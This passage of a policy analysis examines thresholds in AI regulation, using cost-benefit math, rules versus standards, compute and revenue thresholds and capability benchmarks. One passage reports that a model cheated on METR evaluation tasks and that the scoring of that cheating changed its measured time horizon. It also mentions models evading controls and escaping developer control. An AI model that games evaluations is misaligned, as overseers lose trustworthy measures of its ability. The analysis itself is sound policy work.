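A test can make an expensive duty worthwhile by changing p. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones will flag 90 of each kind. Half of the flagged models are then dangerous, which is above the 33 percent cutoff for a pause. Only 10 of the 820 unflagged models, or 1.2 percent, are dangerous. Pausing no models would cost $100 billion in avertable harm. Pausing only the flagged models would cost $45 billion for the false alarms and $10 billion for the dangerous models the test misses.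 The test saves $45 billion, so it is worth running if it costs less than $45 million per model.

This supports the California Report's advice to use compute, at most, as a first filter. But the advantage depends on the quality of the test. If the test flagged half of the harmless models, only one flagged model in six would be dangerous, and officials would have no reason to pause any of them.

### Break-even analysis

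For many AI harms, nobody has an estimate of p that others accept. Officials can then use the break-even analysis that Circular A-4 recommends. A rule breaks even if it reduces the yearly probability of a harm by the rule's yearly cost divided by the size of the harm.

A rule that costs $300 million a year must cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm by 30 percentage points to break even. For a $100 billion harm, it needs to cut the chance by only 0.3 points. The rule can break even in the first case only if the yearly chance of harm without it is at least 30 percent. A chance that high is hard to reconcile with the fact that no AI incident on that scale has been disclosed so far, although newer models may be more dangerous.

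The second case is more plausible but harder to check. If officials expect the rule to halve the risk, it is justified only if the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm is at least 0.6 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 1 percent should support the rule, and someone who puts it at 0.2 percent should oppose it. They may never agree, but they will know that they disagree about this probability.

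The method sets a very low bar for the 2024 reporting proposal. Reporting would cover its estimated paperwork cost, about $750,000 a year across all companies, if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm by 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300.

The method also works when the missing figure is a cost. If a rule prevents an expected $500 million in harm each year and compliance costs $300 million, the rule is worth having unless it causes more than $200 million in further damage to innovation, competitiveness and research. An assessor who can't measure that damage precisely may still be able to judge whether it exceeds $200 million.

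### Rules, standards and who pays for precision

Officials who know roughly which models they want to cover must still decide how precisely to describe them. Legal scholars treat this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a court or agency to decide afterward what the law required. The 10^26 threshold is a rule, while the FRONTIER Act's demand for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is a standard.

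Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, proposed that lawmakers should choose between rules and standards based on total cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules cost more to create because lawmakers have to work out their content in advance. Standards cost less to write but more to interpret when people decide how to act, and more to apply when courts or agencies judge what they did. Kaplow also argued that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is settled later.

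Legislatures and agencies also have different information. Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, draws on Kaplow's model to discuss a legislature that knows only the probability that an act is harmful. Congress is in that position when it writes an AI threshold, because it can estimate that probability for a class of models but cannot examine a model that doesn't exist yet. An agency applying a standard later can examine the model itself, at greater expense per case.

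Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, turn these considerations into a formula. Leaving out some secondary factors, lawmakers choose the level of detail s that maximizes

N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s).

Adding detail to a law makes each application more valuable and each decision under it less costly, but it also makes the law more costly to write. Lawmakers should therefore add detail until the gain from a little more, summed over all applications, just covers the extra cost of writing it. The best level of detail is higher when people apply the law more often and lower when the law goes out of date faster, because detail loses more of its value when circumstances change quickly.

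For frontier AI, N is small and ω is large. Suppose a detailed rule costs $5 million more to develop than a vague standard and saves $100,000 each time someone applies it. The rule recovers its extra cost after fifty applications. If fifteen companies each release two models a year, and the rule is applied once to each model, that takes twenty months. A rule that goes out of date within a year would therefore never recover that cost. On these assumptions, a standard looks better than a detailed rule, although most of the bills rely on numbers.

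There are still good reasons to use numbers. A decision made after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it, and the prospect of paying damages may not deter a company that could never afford them. *Rules versus Standards*, a later article with almost the same title as Kaplow's, makes this point about risky actions that could endanger a whole industry or economy. A rule also helps people who cannot afford legal advice. A large developer can pay lawyers to interpret a vague standard, but a graduate student planning to test a model for dangerous abilities may drop the project. Estimates of the harm from a vague threshold will miss this lost research if they count only developers' legal bills.

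Standards have another weakness in an industry with so few companies. According to *Rules versus Standards*, a large firm has an incentive to perform worse now to get softer regulation later if the regulator plans to learn about compliance costs before deciding what the law requires. An AI developer could, for example, neglect to build cheap testing tools so that testing looks expensive when officials decide how much to require. A small firm has less reason to do this because its costs hardly affect the regulator's conclusion.

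Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is, which helps in diagnosing a bad threshold. The 10^26 rule is over-inclusive because it is simple, and lawmakers could exempt models that handle only weather data without turning it into a standard. A standard can also be too crude if it tells officials to consider only model size. Critics who object to a threshold's poor coverage may therefore want a more complex rule rather than vaguer wording, though such a rule would take more work to write and to read.

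Lawmakers can also combine the two forms. The EU's 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so most developers can tell from a number whether they are covered, while officials keep some discretion over the rest. Congress could also state the purpose in general terms and let an agency set and revise the number. Fon and Parisi's model supports this approach when legislation is hard to pass, because they assume that this difficulty makes each additional detail in a statute take more effort.

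### Notches

A precise threshold creates a notch, a sudden rise in obligations that gives firms a reason to stay just below the threshold. A company planning a slightly larger training run that would cross the threshold will scale it back if the full cost of the new duties exceeds the extra profit from the larger run.

Suppose that every additional 10^25 operations would add $15 million to a developer's profit, and that crossing 10^26 triggers duties costing $20 million. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 would gain only $15 million by crossing the threshold, so it stays below. One planning 2 × 10^26 would gain $150 million, so it crosses. Staying below is more profitable for planned runs of up to about 1.13 × 10^26, or up to about 4.3 × 10^26 if the duties cost $500 million.

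Models then cluster just below the threshold and leave a gap just above it, a pattern economists have found at thresholds in other areas of law. Society loses the value of the larger models. It gains some safety if those models would have been more dangerous, but developers may reach the same capability by other means, such as better data or more efficient algorithms. If they do, models just below 10^26 become more dangerous than they were when officials chose the number, so evidence about p from before a rule took effect can mislead officials afterward.

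Entity thresholds create notches too. A company could delay a product to keep its revenue under $500 million, or shift spending into a category that the law does not count as AI development. If a duty applies only to developers that exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold, a developer can avoid it by staying below whichever is easier to control.

Separate thresholds for separate duties also help, because they replace one large jump in costs with several smaller ones. Averaging revenue over several years reduces the reward for a temporary delay. Officials could also keep the threshold secret, as the White House has done with its testing framework, since a developer can't stop just below a number it doesn't know. But developers far below the threshold may then hold back too, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it consistently. A published threshold with a small jump in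 costs is probably better for innovation than a secret one with no jump.

### A formal model of penalties and thresholds

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how a developer responds to a notch. The notch is the exemption that some AI laws give to open-source models, whose components other people can inspect and change. In the paper, openness is a number from 0 to 1. A regulator chooses the minimum openness, θ, that qualifies for the exemption and sets a penalty for models below it. The penalty represents the burden of complying with the rules for closed models.

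Two companies then play a game. A "generalist" has built a general-purpose model and decides how open to make it. A "specialist" decides how much to improve the model for a particular use. They bargain over how to divide the revenue. Greater openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist but reduces the revenue the generalist can collect, although it also improves the generalist's reputation somewhat and lowers its hosting costs.

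The main result about regulation gives the penalty needed to make the generalist comply:

penalty > θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁).

Here α₀ is the model's original performance and α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work. δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, ε is the generalist's reputational gain from openness, and c is the cost of hosting the model, with ε and c measured per unit of performance. In words, the penalty must exceed the required openness multiplied by the generalist's net cost of full openness. If the regulator doubles the required openness without raising the penalty, a generalist that used to comply may close its model completely.

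Different combinations of threshold and penalty lead to very different outcomes. If the threshold is demanding and the penalty is too low, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off without making the model more open. If both are very high, the generalist may not release the model at all. For a high-performing model, a well-chosen combination makes the specialist better off and the generalist worse off.

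With a weaker model, regulation can help both companies. In one example from Qiu and colleagues, with θ at 0.6 and the penalty at 0.05, the generalist's payoff rises from 0.048 to 0.058 and the specialist's from 0.048 to 0.109. The specialist improves the model so much that the two have far more revenue to share. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that every threshold reduces innovation.

The same example shows that the formula is unreliable for calculating a fine. With the example's values, it gives a required penalty of about 0.2, four times the penalty at which the generalist actually complies. The formula uses the same final performance α₁ whether the model is open or closed, but in the game the specialist can barely improve a closed model. Calculating the generalist's two payoffs directly, with the revenue split held fixed, gives a required penalty of about 0.035. This penalty still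 rises with the threshold in this example, so the general lesson still holds.

That lesson applies to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for releasing a model without government testing. A company earning $10 million a day from a model might pay the minimum and refuse to hand over its code and weights. A lower compute threshold would bring more companies under the bill without making any of them more likely to cooperate. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling penalties to model characteristics such as performance, so that developers of the strongest models can't treat the penalties as a business expense.

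As Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, the model generally treats openness and performance as good and does not count the harm a powerful open model might do. Preventing that harm is the main reason for a capability threshold. The model also has only one generalist, so competition cannot push a developer toward or away from compliance. Its payoffs are in arbitrary units, and the authors chose the equations for costs and revenue without estimating them from company data. The model can show that a threshold and its penalty have to fit each other, but not what either should be for a dangerous model.

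### The value of waiting

The basic decision rule assumes that officials choose only once, but often they could wait and learn more. Waiting is especially valuable when they cannot undo a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for cases such as building on wild land. A government that preserves the land this year can still build next year, but it cannot restore a wilderness after building on it. If it may soon learn what the land is worth, preserving it has an additional value, which economists call quasi-option value. This argument holds even if the government is not averse to risk.

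Releasing an open-weight model is similarly permanent. Suppose a release would bring $300 million in benefits and has a 10 percent chance of causing $2 billion in harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so a simple comparison of benefits and risks favors release, with an expected net benefit of $100 million. Now suppose six months of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefits by $40 million. The developer would then release the model only in the 90 percent of cases where it is safe, for an expected benefit of 0.9 × $260 million, or $234 million, which is $134 million more than releasing it now.

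The same reasoning can favor delaying regulation. A strict law may drive researchers abroad or close startups that will not reopen after Congress repeals it. Suppose a law would permanently destroy $1 billion in economic value and there is a 20 percent chance that the danger it addresses is real. If the danger is real, the law would avert $8 billion in harm. Passing it now has an expected net benefit of $600 million. If Congress could find out within a year whether the danger is real, and the law would still avert $6 billion after the delay, waiting would be worth 0.2 × ($6 billion − $1 billion), or $1 billion. But if most of the harm would happen during that year and the late law would avert only $3 billion, waiting would be worth $400 million, so passing the law now would be better.

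People who want to delay AI products and people who want to delay AI laws can therefore both appeal to Arrow and Fisher. Who is right depends on what is harder to reverse and how much damage happens in the meantime. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) connects AI policy to the Collingridge dilemma, a problem described in 1980. Governments can still change a technology's course early on, when they don't yet know its effects, but by the time they do, the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

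Waiting also helps only if someone learns something from it. If developers disclose nothing about what their models can do, Congress will face the same uncertainty after postponing a law for a year. Some information comes only from use, so a developer that keeps a model private may not discover how criminals would misuse it. Releasing the model to a small group of users would provide some of that information while the developer could still withdraw it.

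This strengthens the case for starting with a monitoring regime. Congress can repeal a reporting duty fairly easily, and the reports help it decide whether to do anything stronger. A pause is legally reversible, but a foreign rival may use the time to catch up, and lifting the pause would not restore the lead.

### Rare and extreme harms

In the examples so far, an assessor is assumed to be able to put some limit on the harm. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, challenged this assumption for climate policy. He was concerned with fat-tailed risks, for which the probability of ever larger disasters falls too slowly for an analyst to ignore them. He argued that when existing knowledge cannot bound the possible damage narrowly enough, this uncertainty can easily matter more than the discount rate.

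Whether a rule is worth its cost can depend on the largest harm the analyst counts, and no data on AI disasters exist to settle where to stop. Suppose a $1 billion AI harm has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a harm ten times larger is only one-fifth as likely. The $1 billion harm then adds $10 million to the expected yearly loss, the $10 billion harm $20 million, the $100 billion harm $40 million and the $1 trillion harm $80 million. The total is $150 million, so a rule costing $300 million a year would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk. Including a $10 trillion harm adds $160 million, which is enough to justify the rule if it removed all the risk.

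According to Weitzman's Dismal Theorem, the expected loss can grow without limit. Nordhaus (2010) explains that standard cost-benefit analysis cannot then be applied. But the theorem depends on particular assumptions about uncertainty and how strongly people dislike risk. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agrees that the choice of probability distribution is important but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet.

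Even where the theorem doesn't strictly apply, the arbitrary stopping point remains a problem for AI. Some people fear human extinction, and an assessor who includes it can justify almost any rule by giving it a probability too small for anyone to refute. Opponents of regulation can argue against almost any rule in the same way, because a pause might delay a cure for cancer or let a hostile government gain a decisive military advantage. If both sides can add unlimited stakes, the result depends on which side used the larger number.

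A better response is to repeat the calculation under a range of assumptions and see which ones change the answer. Carvão and colleagues argue that no policy analysis is free of value judgments, and that analysts should document theirs so that others can contest them. An analyst using the decision rule would therefore report the cutoff for several sizes of harm.

| Avertable harm from missing a dangerous model | Reporting pays above ($20 million cost) | A pause pays above ($500 million cost) |
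|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 17% | 83% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 33% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| $100 billion | 0.02% | 0.5% |

Suppose officials agree only that a model has between a 1 and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If the avertable harm is at least $10 billion, reporting is worth its cost anywhere in that range. A pause is not worth its cost anywhere in the range if the harm is $1 billion, but is worth it throughout if the harm is $100 billion. If two officials disagree about a pause because one assumes the lower figure and the other the higher, a better estimate of the probability won't settle the disagreement. At $10 billion, however, a pause is worth its cost only if the probability is above 4.8 percent, so it would be worth paying for tests that could narrow the range.

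## How well thresholds pick out the models that matter

The decision rule depends on the probability that a model just above a threshold is dangerous, and nobody has measured that for any threshold in the federal bills. But researchers have counted the models on each side of some compute thresholds and compared the results of different tests on the same model. Their findings are enough to show where several proposed thresholds would misclassify models.

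### How many models a compute threshold covers

Epoch AI keeps a list of publicly known models that used at least 10^25 operations in training, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025 the list had 33 models, and Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had central estimates above 10^26. Eight others had no numerical estimate, so more than two may have passed that level. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that probably used more than 10^23 operations.

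An official who treated 10^25 as a measure of danger in 2025 would have examined the oil company Aramco and might well have ignored DeepSeek, the California Report's example of a small but influential developer. The 33 models include Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.1 × 10^25, and Inflection-2, a 2023 chatbot model almost exactly on the threshold, but none from DeepSeek. Epoch also thinks that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models that reason at length before answering, were probably below 10^25.

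Epoch's May 2025 projections show how quickly the number of models above a fixed threshold can grow. They cover only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and count a model and its later variants once. A law that counted each released variant would cover more models.

| Epoch AI scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 | New models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute |
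|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 56 |

In another forecast from 2025, 81 models exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval: 45 to 148) and 165 exceed 10^25 (103 to 306). If Epoch's median grew at a steady rate from 2027 to 2030, it would reach about 118 at the end of 2028, well inside the 45 to 148 interval. The two forecasts roughly agree, but they extrapolate from much of the same history.

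Forecasts of how many models will cross a compute threshold are hard to check against events. Epoch AI expected ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026, but its published estimates support about three: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

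If developers have trained much larger models and kept the figures private, the 10^26 threshold may already cover dozens of models. If they have instead slowed the growth of their training runs, it may cover only a few and miss some of the most capable. Which is true can't be determined from public information, but a reporting duty could reveal it with little burden.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too rough to enforce a threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but with an error of that size the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so an outsider cannot tell which side of the American threshold the model falls on. Epoch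 warns that figures marked "speculative" in its wider database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Officials who want to apply a compute threshold therefore need figures from the developer or its data center.

### The argument over compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler gave the fullest defense of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that training compute was the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. They relied on scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting data. More compute tends to mean less error, less error tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. They accepted that each link is imperfect and called compute a very crude proxy for risk.

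Their second argument is that a compute threshold is harder to avoid than one based on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. With a given design and training method, a developer can't cut compute without making the model less capable, but it might be able to lower a benchmark score while leaving the model about as useful. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, a third of the figure used in earlier examples here, because they assumed cheaper chip rental.

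They concluded that crude measures should trigger only cheap duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that the test results should then determine what precautions the developer must take. They also thought that stricter duties should generally have higher thresholds, which agrees with the decision rule.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in the same year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly, and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised some relevant problems but neglected the more modest use of thresholds as a filter.

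Much of this disagreement depends on which duty the threshold triggers. Almost any correlation between compute and danger will justify requiring a $50,000 report, so Hooker's objection that compute is a crude measure is much stronger against a pause than against a reporting requirement. The objection is also strong when a threshold misses dangerous models, because those models are exempt from every duty, including the inexpensive ones.

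Later evidence has mostly supported Hooker's factual claims. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, which xAI trained on more data than any earlier model, was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. If so, more compute still improves a developer's models when its methods stay the same, but compute is a poor guide to which developer has the most capable model, which is what a regulator needs to know.

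Heim and Koessler also advised counting only the compute used in the main training run, known as pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and downstream developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a nuisance. Yet they cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26.

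The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this makes a difference only when a developer uses a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning, as it may for newer reasoning models. If the later work takes 1 percent as much compute as the main run, the total in this example rises from 2 × 10^25 to 2.02 × 10^25, still about a fifth of the threshold.

### Efficiency gains and a threshold that can only rise

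Better training methods reduce the compute that a capability needs, and the faster they do so, the sooner a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The table shows two possible rates of reduction for a capability that takes 10^26 operations when Congress passes a law.

| Years after the law | If the compute needed falls 3 times a year | If it falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
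| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the illustrative price of $210 million for 10^26 operations, the run in the third year would cost about $7.8 million at the slower rate and just under $1 million at the faster one. Ordinary startups could afford the first, and some university laboratories could afford the second. Neither would have to report the run under a 10^26 threshold, even though they could build the capability that led Congress to choose that threshold.

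Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. By the first two-year review, a developer could reach the original capability with a ninth of the threshold at the slower rate of efficiency gains, or a thirty-sixth at the faster rate. The most officials could do to limit this problem would be to leave the threshold unchanged. If the Under Secretary doubled it to relieve companies with harmless products, a developer could reach the original capability with an eighteenth or a seventy-second of the new threshold.

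Relief might well be justified, because cheaper chips can bring more ordinary developers above a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $210 million training run would cost about $78 million after three years. The threshold can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, because more dangerous capabilities can also become possible below it.

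Lowering the threshold as a capability comes to need less compute has drawbacks. At least 324 models were above 10^23 by mid-2025, so a threshold of 4.6 × 10^23 would probably cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless. Heim and Koessler also point out that an old capability may become less dangerous as institutions learn to cope with it. If software companies use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, a level of hacking skill that alarms officials in 2026 may do little damage in 2029. The argument for letting officials lower a threshold is that doing so is sometimes right, and a law forbidding it would rule it out before anyone has the evidence.

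Officials could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run, for example by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of its compute. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 new models would exceed that threshold in 2030, while 235 models would by then have passed 10^26. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But a relative threshold is based on the leading developers' compute rather than on absolute danger. If the largest run grew fivefold in a year, so would the threshold, and a model that needed testing in January could be exempt in December without having become any safer. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run, which they currently don't.

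### Computation at use

A developer trains each version of a model once, but the model does more computation, called inference, each time someone uses it. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a thousand-token answer. A user with more money could let the same model reason for a million tokens, repeat this a thousand times and keep the best result. That would take 2 × 10^20 operations, a million times as many.

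Two people can use the same model, and one may solve a problem that the other cannot. A threshold based on training compute cannot distinguish these uses. It also doesn't account for the capability a model gains when a company adds software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to work for days. A model can therefore become more capable long after its developer has correctly concluded that the law does not apply.

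In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none attached any duty to inference. He suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering. He offers no measurement for that example, and the trade-off between training and inference surely differs between tasks. Repeated attempts help most when a user can easily recognize a correct answer, as with a computer program that either runs or crashes.

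Epoch AI has concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. If GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, then GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, probably fell below 10^26. A federal law with that threshold might have covered Grok-3 and missed GPT-5.

Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability for much less compute. A recital in the EU's AI Act says that a model's training compute total should include computation used to generate synthetic training data, which would cover some distillation. The recital is harder to apply if the answers came from another company's model, because the small model's developer may not know how much compute went into them.

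Regulators could instead attach duties to inference, the running of a trained model. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that major providers already run the underlying commercial technology for fifteen. Cloud companies, for instance, keep records of their customers' requests. But he judged none of the twenty adequate against a capable government that runs a model itself, and a person who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Monitoring requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run. Duties on inference could supplement a training threshold for models that people access through a cooperative company, but they would do little about an open-weight model on somebody's own machines.

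### Capability scores that disagree

A capability threshold avoids much of this trouble in principle because it measures the ability itself, however the developer achieved it. In practice, officials must choose a test and decide how to run and score it. Recent evaluations of leading models show that each of these choices can reverse the outcome.

IFP cites a forecast of automated research by METR, a research organization. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

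How an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on two and fails four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 percent of the time and its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60 percent and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the two cheating attempts, the rate is 50 percent and the horizon is 16 hours.

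A law that applied to models with a time horizon of at least 16 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol under the first of METR's figures and cover it under the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so no sensible change to the threshold would fix the problem. Congress or the agency would have to write a rule about cheating into the definition.

Whether a score should count cheating as failure depends on what the score is for. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do honest work should count it as failure. An official worried about a model that evades controls should be more alarmed if the model cheats successfully, and it would be perverse to exempt the model for cheating. Officials could require stronger evidence for more burdensome duties. They could require a report if any reasonable scoring puts a model above the threshold, since a needless report is a small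 burden, but require several scorers to agree before ordering a pause.

A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. In September 2026 ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark it runs of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. A threshold of 80 percent would have covered the model with the second harness but not with the first.

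The standard harness is better for comparing developers because every model gets the same help. The higher score is more relevant for estimating danger, since a determined criminal would use the best harness available. But a regulator who always allowed the best harness would have no obvious point at which to stop testing, because a model that passed as harmless would need another test whenever someone wrote a better harness.

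Which models a threshold covers also depends on the subject it tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general capabilities index and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Astra scored 166 on the general index in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable. A general threshold of 165 would cover Astra and exempt Fable, even though Fable was better at software engineering, which is presumably closer to hacking than mathematics is.

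Some dangers have no accepted test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analyzes the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. It finds that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, for which officials still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report four years after Congress passed it.

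Khan was writing about OpenAI's framework, but her criticism also applies to the AI Incident Reporting Act and the Sanders-Casar bill, which both depend partly on whether a model can accelerate AI research. Without an agreed test, a company and an official could disagree in good faith about whether a model qualifies.

Congress need not wait for perfect tests. Officials can use a provisional test to decide which models face a light requirement, then improve the test with the results. The NSA already selects models by their hacking ability. Khan's warning about capacity is harder to answer. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. A capability threshold with that rule would become weaker whenever several companies finished models in the same month, even if the test were excellent.

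### A laboratory with no revenue

Entity thresholds are based on characteristics of the developer, so they don't require agreement on a test score. They can also capture activity that a training threshold misses. According to Transformer, large AI companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a long run. Those experiments may all fall well short of 10^26 operations, but they still add to the company's spending.

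Thresholds have to use the right facts, however. A threshold based on sales would miss a laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI development over the past 36 months and trained one model above 10^26 operations but has sold nothing. Safe Superintelligence had no product on sale in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion.

The laboratory has spent twice the FRONTIER Act's AI spending threshold for a "large frontier developer" but has none of the required revenue, so it stays in the lowest tier. It would have to report on its model and on serious incidents but would not need a risk management plan, registration or an annual audit. A competitor with half the spending and $51 million in revenue would need all three.

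The Commerce Secretary could still suspend the laboratory's model in an emergency. But with no auditor inside the laboratory and no published plan to compare with its conduct, the Secretary would have to rely on the laboratory's own reports.

Other proposals treat the same laboratory differently:

| Proposal | Relevant condition | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | More than 10^26 operations | Covered |
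| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Exempt |
| Great American AI Act draft, main duties | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Exempt |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, and over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Depends on when it spent the money |
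| AI Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | Covered |

Anthropic's draft gives the strangest result, because coverage depends on when the laboratory spent the $2 billion on research. The laboratory is exempt if it spent the money evenly over three years, at about $667 million a year, but covered if it spent it all in one year. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by totaling spending over 36 months, so a developer can't avoid coverage by postponing a purchase until January.

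A revenue condition is supposed to protect companies that cannot afford to comply, but a laboratory with $2 billion to spend can pay an auditor whatever its revenue. Revenue might also indicate how many people use a company's products. That matters for harms that grow with the number of users, but much less for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control or is stolen before release. For those dangers, the spending condition would work better without the revenue condition. It would cover the laboratory and still exempt a bank with large revenues that trained a single $210 million model for its own use.

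Replacing "and" with "or" would cover the laboratory too, but it would also cover the bank. Including the bank may be acceptable if the higher tier requires an annual audit, but would not be worthwhile if it imposes something like a pause.

A fixed dollar threshold also allows more computation over time as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, $1 billion that now pays for nearly five runs of 10^26 operations would pay for almost thirteen after three years. A firm that uses money efficiently may never reach the threshold.

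### What combined thresholds repair

A law can avoid some of these errors by requiring two conditions. As chip prices fall, ordinary companies cross a fixed compute threshold, but a spending condition can exempt them from the heavier duties. However, requiring both conditions also exempts a dangerous model if it meets only one of them. Requiring only one of the two would cover more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones.

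In this hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Two tests each catch 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly cover 10 percent of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. As assumed earlier, a missed dangerous model costs $1 billion, a needless reporting duty costs $20 million and a needless pause costs $500 million.

| Condition for coverage | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Cost of errors, reporting | Cost of errors, pause |
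|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80 | 90 | $21.8 billion | $65.0 billion |
| Both tests | 64 | 9 | $36.2 billion | $40.5 billion |
| Either test | 96 | 171 | $7.4 billion | $89.5 billion |

Reporting should apply to models that meet either condition, and a pause only to those that meet both. The FRONTIER Act has a similar structure, with one condition for its lightest duties and more for the others. But it wrongly requires two conditions for an audit, which is much closer in cost to a report than to a pause.

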